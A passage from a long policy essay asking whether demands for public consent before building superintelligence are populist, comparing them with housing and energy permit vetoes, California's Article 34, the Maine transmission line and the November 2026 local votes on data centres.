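FLI's own release contains both a complaint about procedure and remarks that invite the reader to think badly of the people in charge. Hardin writes that the companies are pursuing a dangerous technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent", a complaint that would apply even if the people running them were virtuous. But the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt says big tech companies use "superintelligence" to mean AI that will "groom our kids" and "make zillions of dollars serving ads". Another signatory, Mark Beall, mentions tech leaders who build "doomsday bunkers".

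Whatever its faults as a reading of the poll, Tegmark's claim about 95% of Americans passes Müller's test, because it still counts the 5% who disagree as Americans. Tegmark adds that experts want a ban too. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, goes further. He complains that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether this is OK, and continues: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." But FLI had asked only Americans, and speaking for humanity on the strength of one national poll is close to claiming the 100 per cent. Still, a poll can contradict the people who commissioned it, which makes it a riskier basis for a claim than a silent majority. Müller points out that populists can always invoke the "real people" against an actual poll or election.

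Daily Maverick, a South African news site, quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying on a podcast that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Harris adds that leading AI executives privately put the chance of human extinction at 20% and are willing to take that risk. He objects to how few people are deciding and how much they are risking, so his objection would still apply if all six were morally faultless, even though it sounds like an appeal to the people against the elite. The site's columnist Steven Boykey Sidley calls his own similar position "anti-monarchy". He wants to put AI to a vote but admits that he has no idea what the question on the ballot would be.

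In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI should be governed by legitimate democratic processes. The newsletter Obsolete answered that such a process would start by deciding whether to build the technology at all. "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance," it wrote. It is true that no one voted for this, but Obsolete also claims to know the result of a vote that nobody has held, which is a populist habit. However, it also suggests finding out through a citizens' assembly or a "Brexit-scale referendum". This is a good defence against Müller's charge as long as the newsletter would accept a decision to build the technology.

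Bernie Sanders is harder to classify. Common Dreams quotes his call after the November elections for the new Democratic majority to "stop the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs". This attack on character comes close to Mudde's definition of populism. But Sanders also cites Hinton and other leading scientists and asks Congress to act, so he shows no contempt for academics or representative institutions. Müller said in 2017 that Sanders was not a populist, because he never claimed to be the only representative of the real America.

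Steve Bannon is the easiest signatory for critics to cite as evidence that the demand is populist. He has openly defended populism, and in a 2018 debate in Toronto he argued that it was the future of Western politics. But he signed the same statement as Obama's national security adviser, a former president of Ireland and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Signing alongside them would fit poorly with a claim that he alone speaks for the American people.

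Laclau would find the coalition less odd. The dangers in the preamble, from lost jobs to extinction, each worry a different constituency, and Bannon and Susan Rice can oppose the same companies without wanting the same future. Critics fault the Statement for the vagueness of "public buy-in", but in Laclau's account, vague phrases like this one hold such alliances together.

### The dispute inside the AI safety movement

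Some people who worry about superintelligence want the campaign to be more populist. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a short post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that a populist movement is coming anyway and that reformers should use it. Its slogan is "AI by the people, for the people". The post, which had drawn no comments, also defends working with uncomfortable allies.

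Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a fuller case for bringing in the general public. For years the field excluded the public "by design", relying on long blog posts and private meetings with officials. Insiders kept quiet because they feared that publicity would start a race to build dangerous AI. They had some evidence for this, since Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. They also feared that job losses and other everyday concerns would push extinction risk out of any eventual law.

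A law written for people angry about data centres could fail to restrict the development of superintelligence. A discount could satisfy people who want lower electricity bills, but not people who fear extinction.

Supporters of a broader movement fear what will happen if AI safety insiders keep their distance from the public. According to Transformer, lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals have filled the gap the insiders left. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, the main complaints about their own community were that it was too insular and its arguments were too theoretical. Alex McCoy, who is building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the public's everyday worries are compatible with a fear of superintelligence. He says people talk about what they feel now, but "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet".

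Both sides could cite the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house in the early morning, and police arrested a twenty-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Transformer reports that officers found a list of AI executives' home addresses in his bag, and that strangers on social media cheered the attack. An opponent of populism could blame campaigners for turning executives into villains. Transformer instead argues that the movement had frightened people before giving them anything political to do.

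The case doesn't settle the dispute. The suspect had written about existential risk, which is the insiders' subject, while many of those who cheered the attack seemed simply to hate rich executives. PauseAI, a campaign group whose online forum he had used, condemned the attack and all violence.

### Whether populism would be a defect

Müller thinks that populism damages democracy even when populists lose, because their followers come to believe that any defeat proves the system is rigged and that fellow citizens who voted the other way don't properly belong. Laclau thought that politics consisted of building a people out of ignored demands. Without it, officials deal with each petitioner separately, and those the system leaves out remain excluded. He would have seen the Statement's coalition as a sign of health.

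Laclau persuasively explains why such movements form, but by his test almost every broad campaign is populist, including those for women's votes and civil rights. If those were populist, calling a demand populist isn't much of a criticism. Müller identifies a real risk for a consent requirement, since the requirement is useless unless the losing side accepts the count.

Suppose a country voted for superintelligence after an expensive campaign by the companies. Opponents would say that industry money had bought the result, and they might be right. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that backs the AI industry, claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. Müller allows citizens to criticise election rules, but he rules out the argument "Because we don't win, it's not really democracy." After the vote, it would be very hard to tell the fair complaint from the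 populist one. Spending limits that both sides had accepted beforehand would make it easier.

In *Populism and Democratic Theory* (2019), Jane Mansbridge and Stephen Macedo think that the core of populism can be good for democracy, but that traits which commonly accompany it, such as a single leader and impatience with deliberation, are often dangerous. In *The meaning of populism* (2019), the philosopher Axel Mueller doubts that anyone can keep the core without the rest, because he thinks hostility to pluralism follows from the core.

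Mansbridge and Macedo also think populism is safer in opposition than in power, which matters for a ban that lasts until the public agrees to lift it. Campaigners without power can only demand that somebody ask the public, but a government enforcing the ban could announce that the people opposed superintelligence without asking them.

### Speaking for the people against regulation

Opponents of regulation make the same kinds of claim. When Donald Trump warned the United Nations about a "globalist scheme", he cast regulation as the project of a remote elite. Müller recalls that Trump, in his first inaugural address, described taking office as a transfer of power back to "you, the people". Müller considers Trump, but not Sanders, a genuine populist, so by Müller's definition the clearer populist in this dispute opposes the ban.

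AI companies have a milder version of this demand. According to Obsolete, "democratizing AI" in Silicon Valley usually means making it cheaper or making models reflect their users' values. Anthropic and a nonprofit once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Anthropic's Claude models. They could suggest changes, but the company decided what to do with their suggestions, and nobody asked them whether the models should be built.

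D'Eramo argues in *Populism and the New Oligarchy* that nobody calls himself a populist, so the word reveals more about the people who use it than about the people they apply it to. Bannon does call himself one, but D'Eramo's suspicion of the word is still useful when an executive uses it against people who want a vote on his product.

### A verdict for each definition

By Mudde's definition, the Statement is not populist, because it lets scientists block the general will and attacks nobody's character. Parts of the campaign are populist, including Sanders's line about greed and Gordon-Levitt's about grooming children, but Harris's objection is not.

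The Statement also passes Müller's test, since the public may say yes to superintelligence. The campaign mostly passes too, though Aguirre's claim to have asked humanity comes closest to failing. The campaign would fail outright if it refused to accept a lost vote.

By Laclau's definition, the campaign is populist and the text has the basic elements of populism. He used the term to describe how politics works, so his definition gives critics little support.

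Urbinati's definition fits neither the Statement nor Sanders. The Statement has no leader who claims a direct bond with the people, and Sanders is working through Congress and a party majority. A referendum would bypass legislators on one question, but that alone doesn't show contempt for them.

The charge of science-related populism is the weakest, although critics of uninformed majorities need it most. Hinton and Bengio signed a text that leaves the judgment of safety to scientists. The charge would become fair if campaigners started denying a real scientific consensus because they disliked its conclusion.

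## Housing and energy permits: how many small vetoes stop building

Critics who fear a vetocracy expect a consent requirement to lead to years of hearings and lawsuits, rather than a majority vote that settles the question, until the people who want to build give up. Most of their evidence comes from American housing and energy, where they have seen this happen with apartment blocks and power lines.

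### From veto players to *Abundance*

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The American president and each chamber of Congress are examples. In his theory, the more veto players a country has, and the further apart their wishes, the fewer changes all of them will accept. But an extra veto player doesn't always block more changes. If one chamber wants to raise a tax by two points and another by six, a third that wants four points blocks nothing more, because it will accept any rise that the other two both accept.

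Tsebelis explained why policies change less in some countries than in others, without judging whether that was good. Fukuyama used the idea to criticize American government. In a 2016 interview that Rinehart quotes, he said that America's many vetoes were tolerable for most of the twentieth century because the two parties overlapped enough to pass major laws together. Then, he said, the parties moved apart and interest groups multiplied.

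In an article from the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy*, the journalist Ezra Klein argued that Americans had plenty of desire to build but that their institutions had become "biased against action". Klein and Derek Thompson developed this argument in *Abundance* (2025), which argues that rules liberals wrote to restrain bulldozing governments and polluting companies now block the homes, railways and clean power that liberals want.

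The meaning of "veto" changed when the term was applied to permits. Tsebelis's veto players block new laws, whereas a neighbour at a zoning hearing blocks a building that existing law might allow. California is the critics' favourite example, yet it has little of the party conflict that worried Fukuyama, because Democrats control both chambers of the legislature and the governor's office.

### The arithmetic of approval

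Suppose a project needs approval from *n* bodies that decide independently, and each approves with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them approve is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for ten bodies and 12% for twenty, even though none of them is hostile. For the project to have an even chance of getting past twenty bodies, each would have to approve about 97% of the time.

The 35% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the ten bodies decide independently. If they all read the same evidence and apply the same standard, a project that satisfies one will satisfy the rest, and its chance of approval stays at 90%. Most real cases probably lie between 35% and 90%, but the chance can fall below 35% if the bodies want incompatible things, such as more parking and fewer cars.

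If ten bodies must approve a project one after another and each takes six months, approval takes five years. The developer pays interest on the land throughout. Opponents can also appeal against an approval, and every appeal is another chance for the project to fail.

Sometimes the threat of a lawsuit is enough to shrink or stop a project. Rinehart describes Habitat for Humanity's plan to build 20 affordable homes in Redwood City, California. Three years after the charity proposed it, a lawyer invoked the state's environmental law to stop it, partly because of the view from his own home. He admitted he had threatened other projects nearby in the same way. One developer removed a floor to avoid a lawsuit, and another abandoned 91 condominiums.

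Who gains and who loses also matters. Suppose a building does $10,000 of harm to each of twenty neighbours through noise and lost light, and saves each of 5,000 renters across the region $100 in rent. The gains total $500,000 and the losses $200,000. But hardly anyone will spend an evening at a zoning hearing for $100, and many of the renters have no vote in the town.

### Who speaks at planning meetings

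Massachusetts requires public bodies to publish detailed minutes, and most towns around Boston record the name and address of everyone who speaks. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, used these minutes to find out who speaks at hearings. They covered every hearing about a project with more than one home in the planning and zoning board minutes of 97 cities and towns from 2015 to 2017. They found 3,123 speakers and matched 2,580 of them to the voter register.

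63% of the comments opposed the project under discussion, and 14.6% supported it. The rest were neutral. The speakers also differed from other registered voters in the same towns:

| | Speakers | Other voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Women | 43% | 51% |
| Share of elections voted in | 50% | 27% |

The register doesn't list who owns a home, so the researchers checked property records for the 85 people who spoke in one town, Arlington. Renters made up 39% of its population but 22% of its speakers. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to attend.

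Older speakers were no more likely to object to new housing than younger ones, so a younger audience might have been just as hostile. Einstein and her colleagues point to incentives instead. Neighbours know about a project and will have to live beside it, while many of its future residents live in another town. Massachusetts sends the official notice to the owners of neighbouring properties, so their tenants may never hear about the meeting.

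The researchers compared the speakers with the wider public by using a 2010 referendum on a state law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning in towns where such housing is scarce. In the towns they studied, 56% of voters chose to keep the law. In Cambridge, 80% did, but only 40% of the comments at the city's hearings supported new housing. Part of this gap may come from the difference between the two questions, since a person can consistently vote for affordable housing across the state and object to an apartment block near her home.

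The speakers had no formal veto, but they could influence the boards that made the decisions. In Cambridge, a developer wanted to turn an abandoned warehouse into four homes. After neighbours complained, the planning board asked for studies of the parking and the ground. The developer came back three months later with a plan for three homes, each with twice as many parking spaces. In Worcester, a poorer city, a developer cut a proposal from 36 condominiums to 24, then withdrew it when neighbours still objected. A housing lawyer told the researchers that "the ability of anyone to delay development is the ability to kill it."

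These are only two cases, which the researchers chose partly because the minutes were unusually full. Every town in Massachusetts works under the same zoning law, so Einstein and colleagues had no towns without hearings to compare. They also warn against returning to the time when developers dominated city politics, and they doubt that the board members represent the public any better than the speakers do. Still, the study is good evidence against treating a public hearing as a measure of what the public wants. Officials who judged "strong public buy-in" by the comments at hearings would be measuring who had the most reason to attend.

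### A consent requirement in California's constitution

California went further than hearings and gave local voters a veto over low-rent public housing. In 1950, the state's supreme court ruled that voters could not call a referendum on a local authority's decision to seek federal money for public housing, because the decision was administrative rather than legislative. Within six months, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *James v. Valtierra*, Californians added Article 34 to the state constitution. It forbids any state public body to develop, build or acquire low-rent housing until a majority of those voting in a local election approve the project.

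Article 34 is a full consent requirement. It specifies the electorate and the threshold for approval, which the Statement on Superintelligence leaves vague, and it prohibits building unless a vote is held.

The real estate industry sponsored it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why California lawmakers are giving up a bid to repeal* (2024), the industry argued that taxpayers should be able to vote on public housing as they did on schools and roads. Its campaign also appealed to white residents' fear of integration and blamed "minority pressure groups" for the demand for public housing.

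Two years later, Los Angeles voters rejected a development of 3,400 homes in Chavez Ravine, a group of Mexican American neighbourhoods. The authorities had already evicted most of the thousands of residents to make way for the new homes. The city eventually gave the land to the Dodgers for a baseball stadium.

In the late 1960s, federal officials named Article 34 as one cause of California's shortage of low-income housing. It would have been hard for them to separate its effect from those of high land prices, zoning and the unpopularity of public housing. Counting lost elections would also miss projects that councils never proposed because they expected to lose.

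Low-income residents challenged Article 34 in federal court. The US government's *Memorandum for the United States as Amicus Curiae* described the central issue as whether a state could single out housing for the poor for a "special and burdensome referendum requirement". In *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969), the Supreme Court had struck down a rule that put fair housing laws to a referendum, but in 1971 it upheld Article 34 by five votes to three. According to the encyclopedia entry *James v. Valtierra 402 U.S. 137 (1971)*, Justice Hugo Black noted that California required referendums on several other kinds of legislation, and he thought courts should not check whether each procedure disadvantaged some group. The legal research service Alexi quotes him as writing that the referendum gave "all the people of a community" a voice in a decision that might raise local spending and reduce tax revenue.

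His phrase covers only the people who already live there, not a family that would move into the new flats from the next town.

Article 34 matters less than it used to. Most low-income housing now depends on tax credits, which don't automatically trigger a vote. Courts have also let cities ask voters to approve a total number of homes in advance, and in 2022 Los Angeles voters authorised up to 75,000 this way. But developers still spend time and money arranging their finances to avoid a vote. In 2023 the city of Millbrae used the article in a way its sponsors probably didn't foresee, suing its own county to stop it from turning a hotel into housing for homeless people. The city argued that the county's decision was invalid because Millbrae's voters had not voted on it, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. A judge tentatively threw the case out on procedural grounds without deciding whether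 the city was right.

Repeal has proved difficult. Voters rejected lawmakers' proposals to repeal or weaken the article by large margins in 1974, 1980 and 1993. A repeal proposal passed the state Senate 40–0 in 2019, according to LegiScan's *CA SCA1*, but stalled in the Assembly. The next one passed the Assembly 73–0 in 2022, according to LegiScan's *CA SCA2*, and was due to go before voters in November 2024.

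Its author, Senator Ben Allen, withdrew it that June. ABC News' *California lawmakers abandon attempt to repeal law requiring voter approval* reports that nobody had organised opposition. The realtors' association had apologised for its part in creating the article, and its private polling found majority support for repeal. But the ballot was crowded, a campaign to explain an obscure article would have been expensive, and two groups that had promised money were fighting each other over rent control. Allen told the Los Angeles Times that everybody wanted repeal but it was hard to make it "anyone's No. 1 priority". The California Secretary of State's (2026) list of measures for November 2026 includes no repeal among those the Legislature proposed.

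### How long environmental reviews take

A federal environmental review can delay an energy project without giving anyone a vote. Many energy projects need one, though they rarely need a referendum. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a major project's effects before approving it. The act doesn't forbid harmful projects, but opponents can sue, arguing that the study was inadequate. If they win, the agency usually has to do more work on it.

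The most demanding kind of review is an environmental impact statement. People who want faster permits often say these take 4.5 years on average, citing the Council on Environmental Quality (2018), the White House office that oversees the reviews. The median in the same report was lower, at 3.6 years, because a few extremely slow cases raised the average. The council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements and uses a slightly earlier endpoint, the date the agency publishes its final statement. On that measure, the median fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. Fifteen of the statements took between 13 and 14 years.

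Most projects never need a full statement. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) examined about 32,000 reviews involving energy and found that 91% took the lightest form, which agencies finish in days or weeks. For low-carbon projects that needed a full statement, the median review took 2.75 years, and for solar projects alone it took 1.75. But the 91% includes office tasks and research grants, and large projects are more likely to need a full statement.

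None of these figures shows how much delay the law itself causes, because they also include time lost when a developer runs short of money or changes the design. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends regulation, says environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. But the White House figures exclude known cases in which an agency withdrew or cancelled a statement, so they miss some projects that were abandoned during review.

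Fear of lawsuits may also make reviews longer. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, found that agencies with short preparation times, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to be sued, and that longer preparation was associated with more wins in court. The agencies handle different kinds of projects, so this is only a correlation, but it could reasonably lead an official to spend longer on a review.

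### A power line through Maine

Massachusetts wanted hydroelectric power from Quebec, but the transmission line had to cross another state. In 2016 Massachusetts passed a law inviting companies to bid for the line. It first chose a route through New Hampshire, but that project failed in 2018 after permit delays and a public outcry over the forest. Massachusetts then turned to a 145-mile line through western Maine, called the New England Clean Energy Connect.

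The developers had applied for their permits in mid-2017. According to the Bangor Daily News (2023), Maine's utilities commission approved the line in May 2019, its land use commission in January 2020, its environmental department in May 2020, the Army Corps of Engineers in November 2020, and the federal Department of Energy in January 2021. The five approvals took about three and a half years. S&P Global's *Avangrid wins final permit for Maine transmission line, but court halts work* (2021) reports that on the day the last permit came through, a federal appeals court issued an injunction against the start of construction. Environmental groups had argued that the Army Corps had not fully assessed the damage.

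Crews raised the first pole in February 2021. That November, 59% of Maine's voters rejected the line in a referendum. The two sides had spent more than $90 million on the campaign, and the opponents included fossil fuel companies that stood to lose money if the line was built. The developers sued the next day. They had already spent $450 million, according to Utility Dive.

In August 2022, Maine's highest court ruled that the referendum could not stop the line retroactively if the developers had done substantial construction in good faith (GBH, 2022). A judge asked a jury to decide whether they had, and nine jurors sided with the developers in April 2023. The line began carrying power in January 2026, about eight and a half years after the first applications. WBUR's *A decade in the making, clean energy power line for Mass* (2026) reports that the delay after the referendum added more than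 $500 million to the cost, which Massachusetts customers will pay.

Both critics and supporters of public consent can cite this case. Critics can point to the delay, since a project expected to save Massachusetts customers $50 million a year spent nearly a decade before regulators, judges and voters. Supporters can reply that a statewide majority rejected it, rather than six habitual objectors, and that no public vote was held before the money was spent. If Maine had required a referendum in 2018, the developers might have lost before clearing a mile of forest, and Massachusetts could have looked elsewhere. Maine got the delay of a consent requirement without the main benefit of an early answer.

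### Where the comparison with superintelligence fails

Housing vetoes do the most harm when a few people block something that would benefit many others. But the risks of superintelligence, if real, fall on everyone, so a voter who refuses it out of fear for her life is trying to protect her neighbours as well as herself, even if she is wrong about the danger.

The incentives that Einstein and her colleagues describe would also work differently for superintelligence. At a zoning hearing, the opponents have the most at stake per person and the supporters are scattered. With superintelligence, a handful of companies expect enormous profits, while the danger is spread over billions of people, most of whom are busy with other things. If officials held open hearings, the companies' lawyers would attend every one. Some campaigners would attend too, but the imbalance that produces NIMBY politics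 would probably favour the companies.

Another difference is the number of decisions. Massachusetts towns rule on hundreds of buildings a year, and a few lost homes each time add up to a shortage. Under the Statement, there would be one decision, or at most a few. A country can tolerate a slow procedure far more easily for something it does once in a generation than for every block of flats.

Extra vetoes also catch mistakes, which the usual arithmetic leaves out. Suppose that each body approves 90% of safe projects but is bad at spotting dangerous ones and approves half of them. If the bodies decide independently, the results are:

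| Bodies that must all approve | Safe projects that pass | Dangerous projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |

Going from five bodies to ten blocks 24 more safe projects in every hundred but only about three more dangerous ones. If safe and dangerous projects are equally common, adding those five bodies is worthwhile only when a dangerous project does at least eight times as much harm as a safe one does good. A bad apartment block almost never does that much harm, though a machine that escaped human control easily could. But ten bodies that rely on the same few experts would tend to make the same mistake, so they would offer much less protection than the table suggests.

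The comparison holds in one respect. A company refused in one country could try another, just as Massachusetts turned to Maine when the New Hampshire route failed, or as a company can move a data centre after a local vote. The first country would then lose the benefits of superintelligence and its people would still be exposed to the danger, whereas a town that rejects an apartment block at least keeps the block out.

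### How a vote acquires lawyers

The critics can accept that everyone at risk should make a single, early decision about superintelligence, and still reasonably doubt that any law would keep the process that simple.

Scott Alexander, who defended the Statement's vagueness, wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the growth of veto points is a "one-way ratchet". After something bad happens, decent people add a veto to stop it next time, and almost nobody removes one. News reports show the victims of a harmful project that a politician approved, but not the people who would have lived in a building that a council refused, so abolishing a veto puts a politician's career at risk. Alexander adds that it may also be a bad idea, since many vetoes exist to prevent real abuses.

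The cases support him on how vetoes grow. Article 34 began as a simple majority vote, and more than seventy years later Californians were still arguing in court about what counted as a vote and what the vote was on. Maine's referendum led to a lawsuit within a day, then to a ruling by the state's highest court and a jury trial. Even a clear result may not last. Rinehart reports that in the 1980s San Francisco's voters rejected housing on the site of the Balboa Reservoir, then approved it, then rejected it again.

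The same could happen to superintelligence. Suppose Congress required 60% approval in a national vote, and a company won 61%. An opponent could still argue in court that the ballot question was misleading, or that the company had since changed the system voters approved. A judge might suspend the permission while she considered the case. Because the default would be prohibition, the opponent would gain time just by getting the case heard. Congress might then create a commission to certify the question and the result, but someone could challenge its decisions in court too.

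But governments and courts do sometimes weaken these vetoes. Courts made Article 34 easier to satisfy by allowing cities to approve thousands of homes in one vote. Federal reviews got faster between 2019 and 2024. National Law Review's *CEQ Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations Leading to a New Look for NEPA* (2026) reports that the White House formally repealed its government-wide rules for these reviews in January 2026, though NEPA itself remains in force. Legislators can also limit in advance who may sue and for how long.

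The people who draft a consent procedure for superintelligence would have to want it to reach a decision. Housing reformers want homes built, so if they write a slow procedure, they fail by their own standards. But some supporters of the Statement would be content if the vote on superintelligence never took place, so critics have reason to look closely at any procedure those supporters draft.

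## The November 2026 local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, the day of the American midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, the warehouses of computers where companies train and run AI. The side that wanted new limits won 40 of them. These voters could refuse something AI companies need, which is the power the Statement's signatories want the public to have, although none of the measures asked voters about superintelligence.

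### Forty of forty-one

National Law Review published the tally after officials had counted the votes on all 41 measures. Most of the 40 places passed a restriction. Others rejected a proposal to allow data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Earlier reports gave different numbers. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reported that at least 33 restrictions had won, because the tracking website it relied on was still waiting for results. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* lists all 45 measures that website tracked. On the morning after the election, 33 restrictions had won, six were ahead, one had failed and five places had reported no results. Trackers also included different measures, so their totals range from 41 to 46.

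The figure Sanders used in the Senate, 46 of 47, covers all of 2026 up to 13 November. McCauley (2026) compiled it for the elections site Ballotpedia in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

The exception on 3 November was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 900 people, but its vote was on the town charter, not directly on a data centre. By 325 votes to 105, residents rejected a charter change that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large new projects. Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI* reports that the change would not have affected the $3 billion data centre that Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor, who opposed the change, said the vote was not a referendum on data centres. Mike Swartz, who had campaigned for the change, blamed the town's ballot wording. The Straits Times'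 *US midterms* quotes him as saying that with that wording "even I would've voted no".

Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, gave a clearer yes on 1 December, when they let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction, as Platt reported in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). They voted on two financing measures, and McCauley points out that neither was directly about whether to build. With these two measures added to Ballotpedia's list, limits have won 46 of 49 votes this year. Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on 8 December and Mandan, North Dakota, on 15 December.

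### From outright bans to a second vote

Ohio held 21 of the November votes. The cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, with 76% and 77% in favour, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

Conneaut, Defiance and several other Ohio cities banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. This allows ordinary data centres but not the giant ones that companies want for AI. The one in Harwood, for example, will have a capacity of 280 megawatts. National Law Review reports that critics see no clear technical basis for the number and think it rests on outdated figures for the size of a typical facility. Companies can also design sites to stay under a cap. Tom's Hardware says that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose largest sites face delays, are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts.

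Some towns chose a pause to give officials time to write rules. The pause proposed in Hollis would last 180 days and cover any new or expanded data centre of at least 2,500 square feet, about the size of a large house.

Janesville, Wisconsin, went further and gave voters a say over a particular project. Under a measure described in Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, the city needs their approval before it sells, leases or approves development of an old General Motors site if the project would cost more than $450 million.

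The measure closest to the Statement's demand is in Emporia, Kansas. Voters there banned "high-impact" data centres, those using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, for ten years, and only another public vote can lift the ban early. This consent requirement has a defined electorate and a measurable trigger. Unlike the Statement's, it also expires, so building these centres becomes legal again after ten years even without a second vote.

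But Emporia's rule may never take effect. Holzman reports in *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers* that the city is still waiting for a court to decide whether the vote was legal.

### What people had against data centres

A data centre a mile from Andrew Groetsch's home in Vineland, New Jersey, hummed loudly enough to make his daughter's windows vibrate. The New Republic found that residents there worried about water, electricity bills, air quality and tax breaks, and didn't seem particularly concerned about AI as an existential risk. Groetsch, who works in construction, thought AI might save him ten minutes of typing but would mostly help his boss.

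The complaint about bills is partly right. In a blog post, *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, Kiran Garimella, who has studied data centres for about a year, finds no good evidence that they raised electricity prices significantly up to 2024 (Garimella, 2026). A later Cornell study, summarised in CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*, used data up to 2025 and found that data centres had raised wholesale power prices, most of all where the grid was already stretched. Poorer rural households bore much of the cost. The two findings are compatible, since they cover different years and wholesale prices take time to reach household bills. Whether voters were right to fear higher bills may also depend on their county.

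Many residents distrusted the companies too much to weigh their promises. Garimella cites the journalist Jasmine Sun's reporting, in which people dismissed every assurance about cooling, jobs or taxes without arguing over the details. Secrecy added to the distrust. Harwood's mayor signed a non-disclosure agreement with Applied Digital, and according to Swartz, construction began 21 days after the announcement.

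Opposition has grown quickly. According to Xataka's *EEUU ha votado en masa contra los centros de datos*, the share of Americans against a data centre in their area rose in Gallup's polls from 47% in late 2025 to 70% in May 2026. In Heatmap's polls, support for one nearby fell from 43% to 21% in about a year. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) adds results from Pew and from Ohio. The polls asked about different things:

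| Poll in 2026 | What respondents said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May | Against an AI data centre in their area | 70% | Xataka |
| Heatmap, August | Against one near where they live | 75% | The New Republic |
| Heatmap, August | For a nationwide moratorium | Over 50% | The New Republic |
| Quinnipiac, September | Would oppose a new one in their community | 72% | The Straits Times |
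| Pew | Not comfortable with a new one in their area | 60% | FOX 2 Detroit |
| Ohio Northern, October (Ohio only) | Against construction in their community | 55% | FOX 2 Detroit |
| Bowling Green State, October (Ohio only) | For a temporary ban on new construction | 71% | Trapnell |

Two universities polled the same state at about the same time and got results 16 points apart. The samples may have differed, but a temporary ban is also easier to agree to, since even someone undecided about data centres can support a pause.

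Money seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate in Mother Jones. The estimate comes from Data Center Resistance, a group on the winning side, which may have overstated the gap. The same article mentions $474 million from Elon Musk, but that went to Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates rather than to these measures. Still, if the companies outspent the campaigns by even 10 to 1, they got very little for their money. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that AI companies could buy a vote on superintelligence, although they would surely spend far more on that one.

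### NIMBYism or majority rule

Some people see the backlash against data centres as NIMBYism on a national scale. In Talking Points Memo's *Is the Data Center Backlash Just NIMBY Run Amok?*, the journalist Josh Marshall describes readers who called it a moral panic driven by anger at Big Tech and said the deals are often good for the towns.

Some of the deals look good. On 1 December, commissioners in Callaway County, Missouri, unanimously approved a tax break for a data centre that the company Crusoe wants to build. KBIA's *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (2026) reports that Crusoe expects the agreement to bring in almost $100 million over 25 years. The head of the local electricity cooperative told the meeting that rates would rise anyway, but by less if the data centre joined the system. A town that rejects such an offer because it dislikes Silicon Valley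 may be hurting itself.

Garimella rejects the label "NIMBY" for opponents of data centres. A NIMBY, he says, opposes a highway or a landfill near home but doesn't mind one elsewhere, whereas about 70% of Americans in both parties oppose data centres whether or not they live near one. The opponents are therefore a majority, unlike the six habitual objectors in San Francisco.

But nearly all the polls he relies on asked about a data centre nearby, so they don't quite show what he needs. They would show overwhelming opposition even if every American wanted data centres built somewhere else. Support for a nationwide moratorium, at more than half, is better evidence, because people who want to stop construction everywhere aren't trying to send it to another town. Three quarters oppose a data centre near home, and the gap between the two figures suggests that perhaps a fifth of the public are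 NIMBYs in the strict sense, opposed to one nearby but not to building them elsewhere.

In Massachusetts, opponents of new housing were overrepresented at hearings compared with their share of voters. On data centres, however, the local majorities agree with the national majority.

The 40 victories still overstate how likely the average town is to vote the same way. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, and residents usually organise a petition where a project has already made people angry. Residents who are happy with their town's data centre, or have never heard of one, have little reason to seek a vote.

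### Garimella's loop

AI companies promise cures for diseases and faster scientific discovery, but most people haven't seen these benefits yet. The companies say they need far more computing power to deliver them, and therefore more data centres. They need local consent to build those quickly, but Garimella argues that people won't consent until they have seen some benefit. He thinks cash doesn't solve this problem, because residents who are suddenly offered a lot of it assume there is a catch.

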